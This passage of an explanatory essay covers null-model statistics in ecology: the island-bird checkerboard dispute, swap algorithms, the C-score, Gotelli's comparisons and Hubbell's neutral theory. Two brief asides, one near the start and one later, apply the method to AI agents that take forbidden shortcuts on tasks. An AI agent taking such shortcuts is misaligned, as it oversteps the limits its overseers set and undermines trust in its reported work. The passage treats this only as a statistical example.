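A and B never share an island in 20 of the 93 tables, a p-value of 22%, so their separation is unremarkable. Six islands are too few for this test to detect even perfect separation. If there were twelve islands, with the same pattern occurring twice, the p-value would fall to 2.6% (924 of 35,169 tables).

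A program that always makes a swap will visit tables with more swappable squares more often, because they are easier to reach from other tables. In the example, tables have 12, 14 or 18 such squares. The C-score counts these same squares, so the program selects tables with high scores too often, which makes real separation slightly harder to detect. In 2004 Miklós and Podani published a correction called the trial swap. The program picks a square at random and, if it can't swap it, counts the unchanged table again, so that every table has the same chance of selection.

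The method would also suit the earlier example of agents that take forbidden shortcuts. Rows would be agents and columns would be tasks, and the fixed column totals would account for differences in task difficulty. An unusually low C-score would suggest that agents tend to take shortcuts on the same tasks, and an unusually high one that they tend to take them on different tasks.

### Diamond and Gilpin's replies

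Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982 and again in 1984. They argued that Connor and Simberloff's results contradicted the conclusion drawn from them, because three of the four sets of species were clearly non-random and the test could not be carried out on the fourth. They also criticized the null model itself. Zhang counts seven criticisms in the 1982 reply and identifies the two that drew the most attention.

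One criticism was that Connor and Simberloff had diluted the evidence by testing whole faunas. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use the same resources in similar ways. In a whole fauna, the few pairs of likely competitors are lost among thousands of unlikely ones, such as hawks and pigeons. The small table shows how an average can hide a pair that stays apart. Its three pairs have C-scores of 9, 4 and 1, an average of 4.67. About 61% of the possible tables have an average at least that high, so the average does not reveal that A and B never occur together. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, carries a similar warning that one table can mix pairs that avoid each other with pairs that cluster together. Simberloff and his colleagues accepted this criticism and later looked separately at species in the same genus or guild.

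The other criticism was that the constraints might already contain the effects of competition. Suppose strong rivals have driven a species off every island with more than ten species. Connor and Simberloff's third constraint would then keep it off those islands in every random table. If one of its rivals lives only on those islands, the two can never share an island in the null model, and their separation will look like chance. The second constraint raises a milder version of the problem, because competition may be why a species occupies so few islands.

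Diamond and Gilpin added that the method could not detect a perfect checkerboard. If species A and B divide the islands between them and species C is absent, each island holds one species. Every shuffle keeps that total, so A and B never share an island in any shuffle either. The p-value is therefore 100%, even if A and B avoid each other on a thousand islands.

These replies show that failing to reject this null model was weak evidence against competition, but not that competition caused the patterns. Later tests by Simberloff's side dropped the third constraint but kept the other two, because a model that ignored island size would have introduced other errors.

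### Ninety-six communities

Much of the dispute had rested on a few lists of island birds. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, analyzed 96 published tables of plants and animals, from sites ranging from quarter-square-metre plots in old fields to large oceanic islands. Most of the original researchers had only wanted to list the species in a place, so they probably had not favoured places where competition was strong.

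Gotelli and McCabe shuffled each table with its row and column totals fixed. To compare tables of different sizes, they calculated a standardised effect size, which is the observed value minus the average of the shuffled values, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled values. Zero means no difference from chance, and a value of about 2 is significant for a single table. All three of their measures differed from chance in the direction that Diamond's rules predict:

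| Measure | Prediction from Diamond's rules | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| C-score | Higher than chance | 2.63 |
| Pairs that never meet | More than chance | 1.25 |
| Distinct combinations of species | Fewer than chance | −0.63 |

The p-value was below 0.1% for each, but the last two effects are modest and would be easy to miss in a single typical table.

The C-score also varied among kinds of organism. Separation was stronger in birds (25 tables), bats (3), other mammals (16) and plants (13) than in reptiles and amphibians (15), fish (3) and most invertebrates (18). Ants were an exception among the cold-blooded animals, but only three tables covered them. Warm-blooded animals need more energy, which might make them compete harder. Gotelli and McCabe warn that the pattern could also have other causes, for example differences in how biologists define species and sites, or in whether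 a table combines animals that live in different ways.

After 1,000 initial swaps, Gotelli and McCabe used the next 1,000 tables, each only one swap away from the last. With a large table, such a sample might vary too little and make the observed value look more extreme than it is. But they got similar results with a different method that fills an empty table one cell at a time, so the sampling is unlikely to explain the whole result.

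Gotelli and McCabe concluded that species in most natural communities share sites less often than chance predicts, but they did not conclude that competition was the reason. Species may prefer different habitats, which produces what they call habitat checkerboards. They may also have evolved in different places and never spread into each other's range, which produces historical checkerboards. These explanations can overlap with competition, because past competition may have led species to evolve different habitat preferences.

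### The Bismarck birds, with the data

In 2001, Diamond and the ornithologist Ernst Mayr published detailed records for the Bismarcks, which let both sides test the original claim. Diamond's side made its strongest later case in *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, by Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2009). They compared each pair of species with a million random tables, in both the Bismarcks and the neighbouring Solomon Islands. In each archipelago, pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to share unusually few islands. Pairs that were unusual in one archipelago were generally unusual in the other too.

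That repetition makes chance a poor explanation. It is less helpful for distinguishing the effects of competition from those of habitat, because a species probably has the same habitat preferences in both archipelagoes.

In *Binary matrices and checkerboard distributions of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago*, Collins, Simberloff and Connor (2011) analysed 154 species on 31 islands. They found 1,516 pairs of species that never shared an island, while their null model predicted 1,221. Connor and Simberloff had therefore been right that chance could produce many such pairs, about four-fifths of the observed number. But the excess was also statistically significant (p = 0.003). Among pairs from the same genus, the observed number was twice the expected number.

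Much of that excess involved species that Diamond called supertramps, which live only on islands with few other species. Collins and colleagues repeated the test for pairs within a genus without these species, and also with an allowance for barriers to travel between four groups of islands:

| Species included | Pairs that never meet | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 27 | 13.2 | Below 0.1% |
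| All species, each kept to the island groups where it occurs | 27 | 19.5 | 0.8% |
| Without supertramps identified by a statistical test | 18 | 12.9 | 9.4% |
| Without the supertramps on Mayr and Diamond's list | 11 | 12.2 | 70.5% |

Whether the last row counts against competition depends on why supertramps avoid rich islands. If stronger competitors keep them out, removing them from the data removes the evidence the test was meant to find, but if they prefer the conditions on small islands, including them creates a false sign of competition.

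Evidence supports both views. Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm argued that large islands have suitable habitat for supertramps along their coasts, and that a species may be confined to species-poor islands in one archipelago but not in another that has fewer species. Collins and colleagues replied that some supertramps, such as the atoll starling, keep to small, remote or disturbed islands throughout their range, regardless of which potential competitors are present. Hawks may explain why another supertramp, the Pacific imperial pigeon, keeps to such islands.

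Collins and colleagues judged that old barriers and routes of colonisation could plausibly explain 20 of the 27 pairs, and that differences in habitat could explain another two. They judged each pair after seeing where the birds lived, so their judgements show that explanations other than competition are possible, but not that they are correct.

In *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011) objected that the analysis ignored over 80% of the available data, wrongly included four species and used far too few random tables. The first objection is correct if the available data include the Solomon Islands, which Simberloff and Collins had analysed separately the year before. The number of tables is a less serious problem for the main results, because 1,000 independent tables give a p-value near 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Judging much smaller p-values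 would take more tables.

### Ranges that never overlap

Both sides had counted pairs of species that never shared an island, but Diamond's original idea also required the two species' islands to be interspersed. A table of species and islands can't show this, because it doesn't record where the islands are. If one species lives only in the west and another only in the east, their rows look just like those of two species that alternate across the archipelago. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, admit that Connor and Simberloff had helped create this confusion by using such tables.

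Ecologists drew the smallest convex polygon around the islands each species occupied, and measured how far the polygons of two species overlapped. In the Bismarcks and the Solomons together, 50 pairs of species from the same genus never shared an island. For 36 of those pairs, the polygons did not overlap. In Vanuatu, no two species of the same genus had completely separate distributions.

Connor and colleagues called two species a "true checkerboard" if they never shared an island, both occurred in at least one island group, and their ranges overlapped more than expected. Only two pairs of species in the same genus qualified, both in the Bismarcks. Neither pair qualified when they required the extra overlap to be statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold of 20%. In the Solomons, 20 pairs of species from different genera met this stricter standard. Species from different genera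 are unlikely to compete closely, so even a true checkerboard can have a cause other than competition.

The test had limited power. Connor and colleagues estimated that it had a 54% chance of detecting an effect if one true checkerboard existed in a Bismarck genus, and a 75% chance if three did. They conceded that they might have missed one or two true checkerboards. But they thought a widespread pattern was unlikely, because only 14 candidate pairs were left in the two archipelagoes after they removed those with separate ranges.

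Their definition of a true checkerboard is also strict, because the two species must share no islands yet have ranges that overlap more than expected. Those conditions are hard to meet together, since species that share few islands tend to have ranges that overlap less. Two strong competitors would fail the test if their ranges overlapped only as much as expected.

A simpler comparison of their counts gives weak evidence for Diamond's view that competition kept some species apart. After removing pairs with separate ranges, 10 of the 102 same-genus pairs in the Bismarcks never shared an island. About five would be expected at the rate for pairs from different genera. In the Solomons there were four such pairs, against an expected 2.6. The evidence is weak because these numbers are small and a single supertramp can account for several pairs.

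Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson objected in 2015 that Connor and colleagues should have compared whole geographic ranges rather than treating each archipelago separately. They also criticised the lack of maps and of information about vagrants, birds that reach an island without founding a population. Their test case was the pair of cuckoo-doves that Diamond had used 40 years earlier. They argued that a map of the two species' ranges clearly showed that competition was needed to explain them.

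Connor, Collins and Simberloff replied in 2015, in a paper also titled *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions*, that looking at a map, Diamond's method in 1975, still could not show how much overlap to expect by chance. In their analysis, the two doves never shared an island and occurred in the same island group, but their ranges did not overlap significantly more than expected. They doubted that using worldwide ranges would change this, though neither side had done the calculation. They also argued that a vagrant bird may reach an island and fail to settle because of predators, poor habitat or too few companions. Vagrants weaken the idea that a species is absent because it can't cross the sea, but they don't rule out these other explanations.

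The doves show how much a null model can establish. Collins and colleagues found that the two species occupied 5 and 15 of the 31 islands and never shared one. Every pair of species in that genus shared at least one island in each of their 1,000 random tables, even when each species had to stay within its actual island groups. Independent settlement is therefore a very poor explanation. But they listed history and habitat as possible causes of the separation, and one of the doves is on Mayr and Diamond's list of supertramps.

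### What the dispute settled

According to Collins and colleagues, researchers on both sides generally came to agree that, for many questions, a null model should preserve the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupies. Both sides also began to focus on closely related species and to examine unusual pairs one by one. The meta-analysis made it hard to argue that most communities look random.

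The role of competition among the Bismarck birds remains unresolved. In a 2015 book, Sanderson and Pimm called the analysis of species co-occurrence a solved problem, but Eichhorn, who reviewed the book, was not persuaded. He noted that some related species, such as two freshwater ducks in Vanuatu, share islands more often than expected by chance. Sanderson and Pimm attributed the ducks' overlap to a shared need for habitat, but attributed the separation of other related species to competition. If researchers choose the explanation after seeing the pattern, almost any result can appear to support their theory.

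Connor and colleagues concluded in 2013 that competition, if present, had little effect on which islands the birds occupied, and that only careful fieldwork and experiments could show which species compete. A more specific test uses supertramps. If they are weak competitors, they should have some compensating strength, such as an ability to reach remote islands or to live in many habitats. Collins looked for both in 2006 and found neither, but the available measures were crude, and he and his colleagues regard the result as only weak evidence against competition.

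## How can a null model hide an effect or invent one?

In the dispute over island birds, critics of a null model usually said that it hid competition, and its defenders replied that a looser one would find competition everywhere. A null model can make either error. It hides real competition if it contains the effect it is supposed to exclude, and it makes chance look like competition if it omits some ordinary difference between species or sites.

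Some risk of error always remains, as the ecologists Robert Colwell and David Winkler explained in 1984 (quoted in McClain 2007). A null hypothesis compares the data with patterns "generated by a particular model of the world" rather than with randomness as such, and that model can be wrong.

### The survivors of competition

Colwell and Winkler simulated the evolution and spread of species, so they knew whether competition had occurred. When they drew null communities from the species that had survived competition, the role of competition looked smaller than it was. They called this the Narcissus effect, because the pool of species already reflects the competition that the test is meant to detect.

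Suppose a region once had 20 bird species in ten pairs, and the two members of each pair ate the same food. Competition then wiped out one member of every pair. An island now holds nine of the ten survivors, and no two of them share a food. A null model that draws nine species from the survivors gives this result every time, so the p-value is 1. If it drew from the original 20 species, only 3% of draws would avoid every shared food.

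Constraints can hide competition in the same way, though usually less completely. Suppose a strong competitor lives on six of twelve islands. A weaker species once lived on six islands, but has died out on the three it shared with the stronger one. If a null model fixes the weaker species' total at three islands, the two species are apart in 20 of the 220 possible arrangements, or 9%. The result is therefore not significant, even though the stronger species excluded the weaker one everywhere they met. Molina and Stone (2019) point out in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* that a species may also be more common than a close relative only because it arrived or evolved first.

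The obvious remedy is to draw from a pool that predates the competition, but ecologists rarely have one. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, suggests testing the totals themselves with a statistic called the variance ratio:

V = (variance of the number of species per site) / (sum of the variances of the individual species' rows)

Each row shows where one species lives, with a 1 for each site where it is present and a 0 for each site where it is absent. If species settle independently and all sites are equally suitable, V should be about 1. If competition limits how many species can live together, the sites will hold similar numbers of species and V will be lower.

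This can detect the perfect checkerboard that Connor and Simberloff's model could not. If two species divide twelve islands evenly, each island has exactly one species and V is zero. When the null model fixes only the species totals, only one arrangement in 924 separates the two species completely.

But V rises when some sites can support more species than others, which can mask a limit on the number of species per site. The remedy therefore works best where sites are alike. For 17 species of finch on 19 West Indian islands, Gotelli found a V of 1.23, with no sign of such a limit.

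### Species that could never have met

A pool can also be too wide. Suppose species A lives on five of six western islands and species B on five of six eastern ones, and neither has ever crossed the sea between them. If the null model lets both species settle anywhere, they share no island in only 2.7% of shuffles, and the researcher wrongly concludes that they compete. If each species must stay in its own island group, no shuffle puts them on the same island, so the p-value is 100%.

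Ecologists therefore try to restrict each species to places it could plausibly have reached, as Collins and colleagues did for the Bismarck birds. But if B failed to settle in the west because A was already there, confining B to the east builds the effect of competition into the null model. Present-day ranges can't show whether A kept B out of the west or B couldn't get there, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as how far B can fly or where it used to live.

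Incomplete records can also hide an effect. The EcoSim manual notes that ecologists often fail to report species that they expected at a group of sites but found at none. Competition may have eliminated those species. Even when researchers list such a species, its row total is zero, so a null model with fixed species totals leaves it absent from every shuffle.

Colwell and Winkler described another bias, the Icarus effect, which arises when the ability to reach islands is correlated with other traits. One example involves the number of species per genus, a group of closely related species. A small random sample of species has fewer species per genus than a large one, so chance alone can produce the low numbers on islands that ecologists long took as a sign of competition between close relatives. According to Gotelli's 2001 essay, islands seem to have slightly more species per genus than chance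 predicts once this sampling effect is taken into account. One possible reason is that close relatives have similar needs and are similarly good at reaching islands.

Suppose a mainland has ten genera of four species each. A random draw of ten species would include about seven genera on average. But if only five of the genera can cross the sea, ten island species can belong to at most five genera, even if competition spreads them as evenly as possible. This bias makes relatives seem to cluster together, however strongly they compete. To avoid it, the null model should draw only from species that can make the crossing.

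### A few competitors among many

Diamond and Gilpin complained that testing a whole fauna dilutes the evidence from the few species likely to compete. This dilution can be severe. For example, a fauna of 45 species has 990 pairs. If each pair has a 20% chance of never sharing an island even without competition, and we treat the pairs as independent for simplicity, we would expect 198 pairs never to share one. A researcher would need to find about 220 such pairs to reject the null model at the 5% threshold.

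Suppose competition keeps ten of the pairs apart completely. About two of the ten would have been apart anyway, so the expected count rises by eight, to 206. The test would detect the competition only about one time in seven.

If all ten pairs belong to a guild with 20 pairs, the same competition is easy to detect. About four of the 20 pairs would never meet without competition, compared with about twelve with it. Chance alone would produce twelve or more only about once in 10,000 tests. Colwell and Winkler found a related pattern in their simulations, where competition became harder to detect as they loosened the taxonomic limits on the species they sampled. They called this the J. P. Morgan effect.

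Guilds work as a remedy only if the researcher defines them before looking at the distributions. Anyone who tries several groupings and keeps the most striking one will tend to find an effect even in random data. Testing every pair separately has the same problem, because about 50 of the 990 pairs would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Treating unequal species as equal

Chance can produce many pairs of species that never share an island because some species are rare. Suppose four species settle twelve islands independently, with twelve occurrences in total. If each species lives on three islands, we expect 2.3 of the six pairs never to share one. If one species lives on nine islands and the others on one each, we expect 3.5. Under a null model that treats the species as equally common, the extra separated pairs will tend to look like evidence of competition.

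The same error appears in Gotelli's finch data. Of the 136 species pairs, 91 never shared an island. Shuffling all the occurrences freely gave an average of 71 such pairs, so the observed number looked highly significant (p = 0.1%). The apparent excess disappeared when each species kept its actual number of islands. The average was then 95 if all islands were equally suitable, and 89 if each island also kept its actual number of species.

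The ecologist J. Bastow Wilson called this tendency to find patterns in random data the Jack Horner effect. In a 1993 study, for example, Fox and Brown tested whether desert rodent communities in North America favour an even mix of species with different ways of life. Their null model implicitly treated all species as equally common. Wilson and, separately, Stone and colleagues later accounted for how common the species were and where they ranged, and the pattern was no longer significant.

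Differences between sites can mislead, just as hard tasks made two agents' shortcuts look coordinated. But using the observed totals to correct for these differences can cause a new error. Gotelli's second data set came from 25 small ant traps set in a Virginia field for 48 hours. Thirteen traps caught nothing, and the rest caught one to three species each. In one null model, a species' chance of being placed in a trap was proportional to the number of species that trap had caught.

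The ants then seemed to avoid one another (p = 0.7% for the C-score). The traps stood close together in one open field, so some may have been empty largely by chance. The null model treated these chance differences between traps as lasting ones, then added more random variation. Its shuffles put more species into some traps than the real field did, which made the real ants look unusually separated. When Gotelli treated all traps as equally suitable, the p-value was 68%.

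A better remedy is to measure site quality independently. EcoSim, for example, lets users weight each site by its quality and each species by its ability to spread. An island's area can then help predict how many species it holds without using the observed number. Gotelli and Ulrich list using traits such as habitat suitability among the remaining challenges for null models.

### Gotelli's comparison of nine null models

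In a 2000 paper, Gotelli measured how often different null models produce these errors. A null model can treat all species as equally common, make each species' chance of occurring proportional to its observed total, or fix that total exactly. The same three options exist for islands, which gives nine combinations. Gotelli tested each with four statistics: the C-score, the variance ratio, the number of species pairs that never share an island, and the number of distinct species combinations.

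To measure false positives, Gotelli created random tables from the totals in the finch data, using four recipes:

- scatter all 55 occurrences at random over the whole table
- scatter each species' occurrences at random among the islands
- scatter each species' occurrences, favouring islands with more species
- scatter each species' occurrences, favouring larger islands

None of the recipes included any interaction between species. Gotelli made 100 tables for each test and compared each table with 1,000 shuffles, counting results in the most extreme 5% at either end as significant. A test that worked properly should therefore have rejected about 10% of the tables. For the C-score, the actual rates were:

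| Treatment of species | Islands equal | Islands proportional | Islands fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Proportional to observed totals | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Fixed at observed totals | 8% | 27% | 10% |

Fixing the species totals made by far the largest difference. Gotelli described all three null models in the bottom row as safe from false positives, but the 27% rate shows that the middle one is not safe with the C-score. That null model produced the false pattern among the ants.

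To measure power, Gotelli started with an artificial table, published by Diamond and Gilpin in 1982, of 20 species on 20 islands, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never met. He gradually destroyed the pattern by swapping randomly chosen cells within each row. The C-score, tested with row and column totals fixed, remained significant until about half of the cells had changed places. The number of pairs that never meet was much less reliable, because a single new occurrence can break up a perfect checkerboard.

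Gotelli concluded that fixed totals do not prevent a test from detecting structure, even though competition may have influenced those totals. The experiment shows that fixed totals don't always hide structure, but its starting table was more extreme than any real one, so it provides little evidence about weak competition. The two-species checkerboard shows that fixed totals can sometimes hide even perfect separation.

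For lists of species on islands, Gotelli recommended the C-score with both species and site totals fixed. For standard samples from one uniform habitat, such as the ant traps, he recommended fixing the species totals and treating all sites as equal.

### Objections to the comparison

Chai Molina and Lewi Stone, a co-inventor of the C-score, argue that such comparisons cannot identify the best null model. They mainly criticize a 2010 extension, in which Ulrich and Gotelli compared 84 tests for species abundance data, but also apply their criticism to the 2000 paper.

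Part of the objection concerns the term "type I error". By definition, a test with a 5% threshold rejects 5% of the data sets that its own null model generates. Most of Gotelli's random tables came from other procedures, so rejecting one of those tables was correct, because the test's null model had not produced it. Molina and Stone call the ability to reject such tables power, and object that the comparison rewards tests for having little of it. A test that ignored the data and rejected its null model at random one time in twenty would get a perfect score at this stage, although it would fail the later test on structured tables.

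Their more serious objection is that the comparison is circular. If researchers know which recipe best represents a community without interactions, they should use it as the null model. Otherwise, they have no reason to judge other null models by it. Null models that resemble the chosen recipe will do better in the comparison, whichever recipe that is.

The 2000 results show signs of this. Three of Gotelli's four recipes kept each species' total fixed, as the best-performing null models also do. The null model that treats all species and islands as equal is the same as the first recipe, so it should have rejected about 10% of that recipe's tables. Its average across all four recipes was 76%, so it must have rejected about 98% of the tables from the other three.

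The comparison is still useful despite the circularity. An ecologist wants to know whether species interact, and would be wrong to infer interaction from any of Gotelli's random tables, whatever statisticians call the mistake. Fixing both totals also has a mathematical justification. If chance treats all islands alike, every table with the same totals is equally likely, whether or not the species are equally common. The same is true if a species' odds of living on an island are the product of one number for the species and another for the island. In either case, a test that compares only tables with the same totals has the correct false positive rate, even if those numbers are unknown.

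The argument fails if different islands suit different species. If one bird needs forest and another needs beaches, the test may reject the null model even though the birds do not compete. Researchers cannot learn from comparisons on artificial tables whether the islands of a real archipelago differ in this way.

Molina and Stone therefore recommend choosing the null model based on knowledge of the place and the species. They also suggest testing its robustness by gradually changing one assumption and checking whether the false positive rate stays near its intended level. For example, a researcher whose null model fixes the species totals could let them vary by up to the likely counting error. This advice is sounder than Gotelli's ranking but harder to follow because, as they acknowledge, few guidelines exist for testing ecological null models this way.

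### When a high score has two possible causes

Even with a suitable null model, a researcher can be misled if the statistic doesn't measure what they think it does. The C-score and the number of species pairs that never occur together are both supposed to measure how much species stay apart. Gotelli shuffled the finch table 10,000 times and kept the version with the most such pairs. It had 98, compared with an average of about 90, but its C-score was unremarkable (p = 0.67).

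*Pattern detection in null model analysis* (Ulrich and Gotelli, 2013) cast doubt on earlier claims of separation across whole communities that were based on the C-score with row and column totals fixed. Gotelli had recommended this combination in 2000, and Gotelli and McCabe had used it on 96 communities.

One reason for doubt is that an island with T species always contains T(T − 1)/2 pairs of species. Fixing the number of species on each island therefore fixes the total number of times that pairs share an island, so one pair can share islands less often only if another pair shares them more often.

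In the earlier table of three species on six islands, species A and B never met, A and C met twice, and B and C met once, which gave an average C-score of 4.67. After the swap, each pair met once and the average fell to 4. When species are equally common, as they were there, the average depends only on how unevenly the meetings are divided among the pairs. The higher score could mean that A and B avoid each other, or that A and C like the same islands.

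The 96 communities are therefore stronger evidence that species are not arranged at random than that species tend to avoid one another. Ulrich and Gotelli suggest combining several statistics and examining individual pairs of species or sites to find where a pattern comes from.

### Comparing several null models

Every null model assumes something about what the world would look like without the suspected cause, and the data alone cannot confirm that assumption. Gotelli therefore recommends comparing the results of several. The p-values below give the share of shuffles in which species were at least as separate as in the real data:

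| Null model | Finches, C-score | Finches, pairs that never meet | Ants, C-score | Ants, pairs that never meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All species and sites equal | 100% | 0.1% | 99% | 5% |
| Species totals fixed, sites equal | Below 0.1% | 87% | 68% | 86% |
| Species totals fixed, sites proportional | Below 0.1% | 55% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Both totals fixed | Below 0.1% | 24% | 20% | 18% |

Comparing null models shows which assumptions a result depends on. The finches' C-score is significant in all three null models that preserve the species totals, so it does not depend on how the islands are treated. The number of species pairs that never occur together is significant only when the null model does not fix each species' total. Among the null models that do fix the species totals, the ants appear separated only in the one that makes a trap's chance of receiving a species proportional to the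 trap's catch.

Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. If Gotelli's nine null models and four statistics gave 36 independent tests, random data would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false positive at the 5% threshold. The risk is lower because the tests overlap, but Gotelli concedes that researchers can be tempted to search for an analysis that supports what they already believe. A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the main null model and statistic before seeing the results, justifying the choice based on the species and sites, and reporting all the alternatives.

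## Does a good fit by a neutral model rule out selection?

The null models in the bird dispute assumed that some species are common and others rare. In his 2001 book *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*, the ecologist Stephen Hubbell tried to explain that difference as a result of chance. His neutral model includes births, deaths, migration and the origin of new species, and no species has an advantage. The model closely matched the numbers of common and rare trees in a Panamanian forest.

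Ecologists had usually explained such numbers by niches, the conditions and resources that each species needs. Niche differences cause selection when they give one species a systematic advantage over another, even if only in certain places or only while the species is rare. Models with strong niches can fit the same data about as well as a model without niches, so a good fit by the model without niches doesn't show that niches don't matter.

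### How Hubbell's model works

The theory covers species that compete for the same kinds of resources, such as trees in a forest. A local community contains J individuals and receives immigrants from a much larger surrounding region, the metacommunity. Every individual, whatever its species, has the same chances of dying, reproducing, migrating and founding a new species.

In 2003 Volkov, Banavar and colleagues, in *Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology*, wrote the local part of the model as two rules. Hubbell was a co-author. At each step, one of two things happens:

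- With probability 1 − m, the model picks two individuals at random. If they belong to different species, a fair coin decides which of them dies, and the other's offspring takes its place.
- With probability m, the model picks one individual at random and replaces it with an immigrant. The chance that the immigrant belongs to a given species equals that species' share of the metacommunity.

Suppose the immigration probability m is 0.1 and a species holds 30 of the J = 100 places in a local community but only 20% of the metacommunity. At each step it gains an individual with probability 20.5% and loses one with probability 21.5%. Local births and deaths contribute 19.1 percentage points to each figure, so they favour neither growth nor decline. The difference comes from immigration, which pulls the species towards its 20% share of the metacommunity. A species with n local individuals and a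 metacommunity share p changes by m(p − n/J) individuals per step on average, and any departure from that average is drift.

If m is 0, nothing opposes drift, so one species eventually takes over. If m is 1, the local community is a random sample of the metacommunity.

Drift removes species from the metacommunity too, and new species replace them because each birth has a small probability ν of founding one. The metacommunity's diversity depends on a single number, θ = 2Nν, where N is the number of individuals. In a region with a billion trees, for example, θ = 50 means that one birth in 40 million founds a species. A region with half as many trees and twice the rate of new species would have the same θ, so neither N nor ν can be estimated from abundances alone.

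### Unequal numbers from equal species

Imagine counting a random sample of the metacommunity one individual at a time. After i individuals, the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet seen is θ/(θ + i). Adding these chances gives the expected number of species in a sample of J individuals:

S = θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + J − 1)

With θ = 5 and J = 100, the first individual always belongs to a new species, the second does so with probability 5/6, and the hundredth with probability 5/104, or about 5%. The 100 probabilities sum to 15.7, so we expect about 16 species. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 27 species, because most of the additional individuals belong to species already sampled.

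The number of individuals varies widely between species. Of the 16 species in the smaller sample, about five appear only once and, on average, one has more than 20 individuals. The regional pattern, which ecologists call a log-series, has many rare species and a few very common ones, even though all the species are equally good at surviving and reproducing. Being common is therefore poor evidence that a species has an advantage.

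When immigration is limited, rare species die out of a local community more easily and take longer to return. Volkov and colleagues estimated θ at about 47 and m at 0.1 for a plot in Panama with 21,457 trees. With that θ, a random sample of the metacommunity would contain about 290 species. Limited immigration reduces the expected number to 225. This matches the plot because they set θ to reproduce the observed count.

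### Null models and neutral models

A null model randomises data, whereas a neutral model simulates a process that could have produced them. Gotelli and McGill blame much of the controversy over Hubbell's theory on a failure to distinguish the two.

A null model takes its constraints, such as the number of islands each species occupies, directly from the data. A neutral model needs rates of migration and speciation, which ecologists can almost never measure, so they usually choose the values that make the model fit best. This favours a good fit and increases the risk of a false negative. Geneticists have an advantage because they can estimate the pace of drift from DNA changes that leave proteins unaltered.

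Independent estimates can reveal a problem with a neutral model even when it fits the data well. In 2003 the ecologist Robert Ricklefs estimated the size of the metacommunity for tropical American trees and combined it with Hubbell's value of θ. According to Gotelli and McGill, the model then implied that an average tree species would die out after nine generations, a lifespan most ecologists would consider impossibly short.

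A null model that fixes each species' total preserves many differences between species and removes only their effects on one another, while a neutral model removes both. Rejecting a neutral model therefore doesn't show that species compete, because one species may survive better than another in the local climate.

Data generated by a neutral model can fail a null model test. In 2004 Werner Ulrich used a neutral model to generate tables of species and sites, then tested them as if they were real data. Some showed significant separation between species. This happened because offspring tend to settle near their parents, so each species formed patches, even though nothing in the model made species avoid one another. The typical effect was about 0.5 on the standardised scale, compared with an average of more than 2.6 in the 96 communities that Gotelli and McCabe analysed. Neutral patches could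 therefore explain only a little of the separation in those communities.

Hubbell's theory has served both as a null hypothesis and as an explanation. *The Aims and Structures of Ecological Research Programs*, by the philosopher of science Bausman, follows the ecologist Graham Bell in calling these the weak and strong uses of a neutral model. In the weak use, a good fit means only that competition isn't needed to explain the data, and it doesn't support drift. The strong use is the claim that drift, migration and the origin of new species were real and important causes. It needs more support, including a comparison with simpler models and direct checks of the assumptions.

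Ecologists went wrong when they moved from one use to the other. A researcher might fit a neutral model's parameters, fail to reject the model, and conclude that drift had shaped the community. Gotelli and McGill observe that early tests of the theory as an explanation lacked a suitable null hypothesis. Whether neutrality should be the default explanation is a separate question.

### The forest on Barro Colorado Island

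The main test case for neutral theory was a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Hubbell co-founded the plot project in 1980, and its researchers regularly count every tree above a minimum size. Neutral theory's usual competitor was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of species' abundances follow a bell curve. The lognormal describes the shape of the data without specifying the process that produced them.

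McGill (2003), in *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity*, compared the two curves on several data sets and found that the neutral one fitted better less than half the time. He concluded that there was no evidence for preferring it to the simpler lognormal. Volkov and colleagues replied that he had relied on simulations that might not have settled down. They derived an exact formula for the neutral curve and fitted both curves to the Barro Colorado trees:

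| | Neutral model | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters, by their count | 1 | 3 |
| Misfit (chi-square) | 3.20 | 3.89 |
| Chance of a worse fit if the model is true | 98.8% | 91.9% |

The neutral curve fits slightly better with fewer parameters. Comparing parameter counts slightly favors it, because θ is set by the observed number of species, whereas the lognormal has to fit that number. More importantly, the data are far from rejecting either curve. Volkov and colleagues sorted 225 species into about a dozen abundance classes, too few to distinguish such similar curves. They acknowledged that the lognormal did slightly better in a Malaysian forest, and that such fits are not an adequate test of the underlying theory.

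### Coral reefs

Dornelas, Connolly and Hughes (2006), in *Coral reef diversity refutes the neutral theory of biodiversity*, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the abundances within coral communities better than neutral models did. Corals had seemed an ideal case for neutral theory because they compete for space, stay in one place as adults and spread through drifting larvae.

They also tested the similarity between communities, which cannot be measured from the abundances of a single community. On a commonly used scale, similarity runs from 0, for communities that share no species, to 1, for communities with the same species in the same numbers. The neutral models that best fitted the abundances implied heavy immigration, which should keep communities alike. Simulations with those parameters gave average similarities of 0.77 to 0.88 on reef slopes, depending on the region. The real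 averages were between 0.25 and 0.60, and similarity varied much more among real pairs of communities than among simulated ones.

This is strong evidence against that neutral model, but it doesn't support the usual alternative. Earlier critics had expected niches to make communities more alike than drift would, because the same species should win wherever conditions are similar. The coral communities were less alike than the neutral model predicted. Dornelas and colleagues attribute this to environmental conditions that vary unpredictably from place to place and over time.

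*Patterns of relative species abundance in rainforests and coral reefs* (2007) still defends a simpler theory of reefs. It argues that ecologists can make progress by assuming that species in rich communities affect one another only weakly. That assumption is weaker than neutrality, since two species can have no effect on each other and still differ in how well they survive.

### Less freedom to fit

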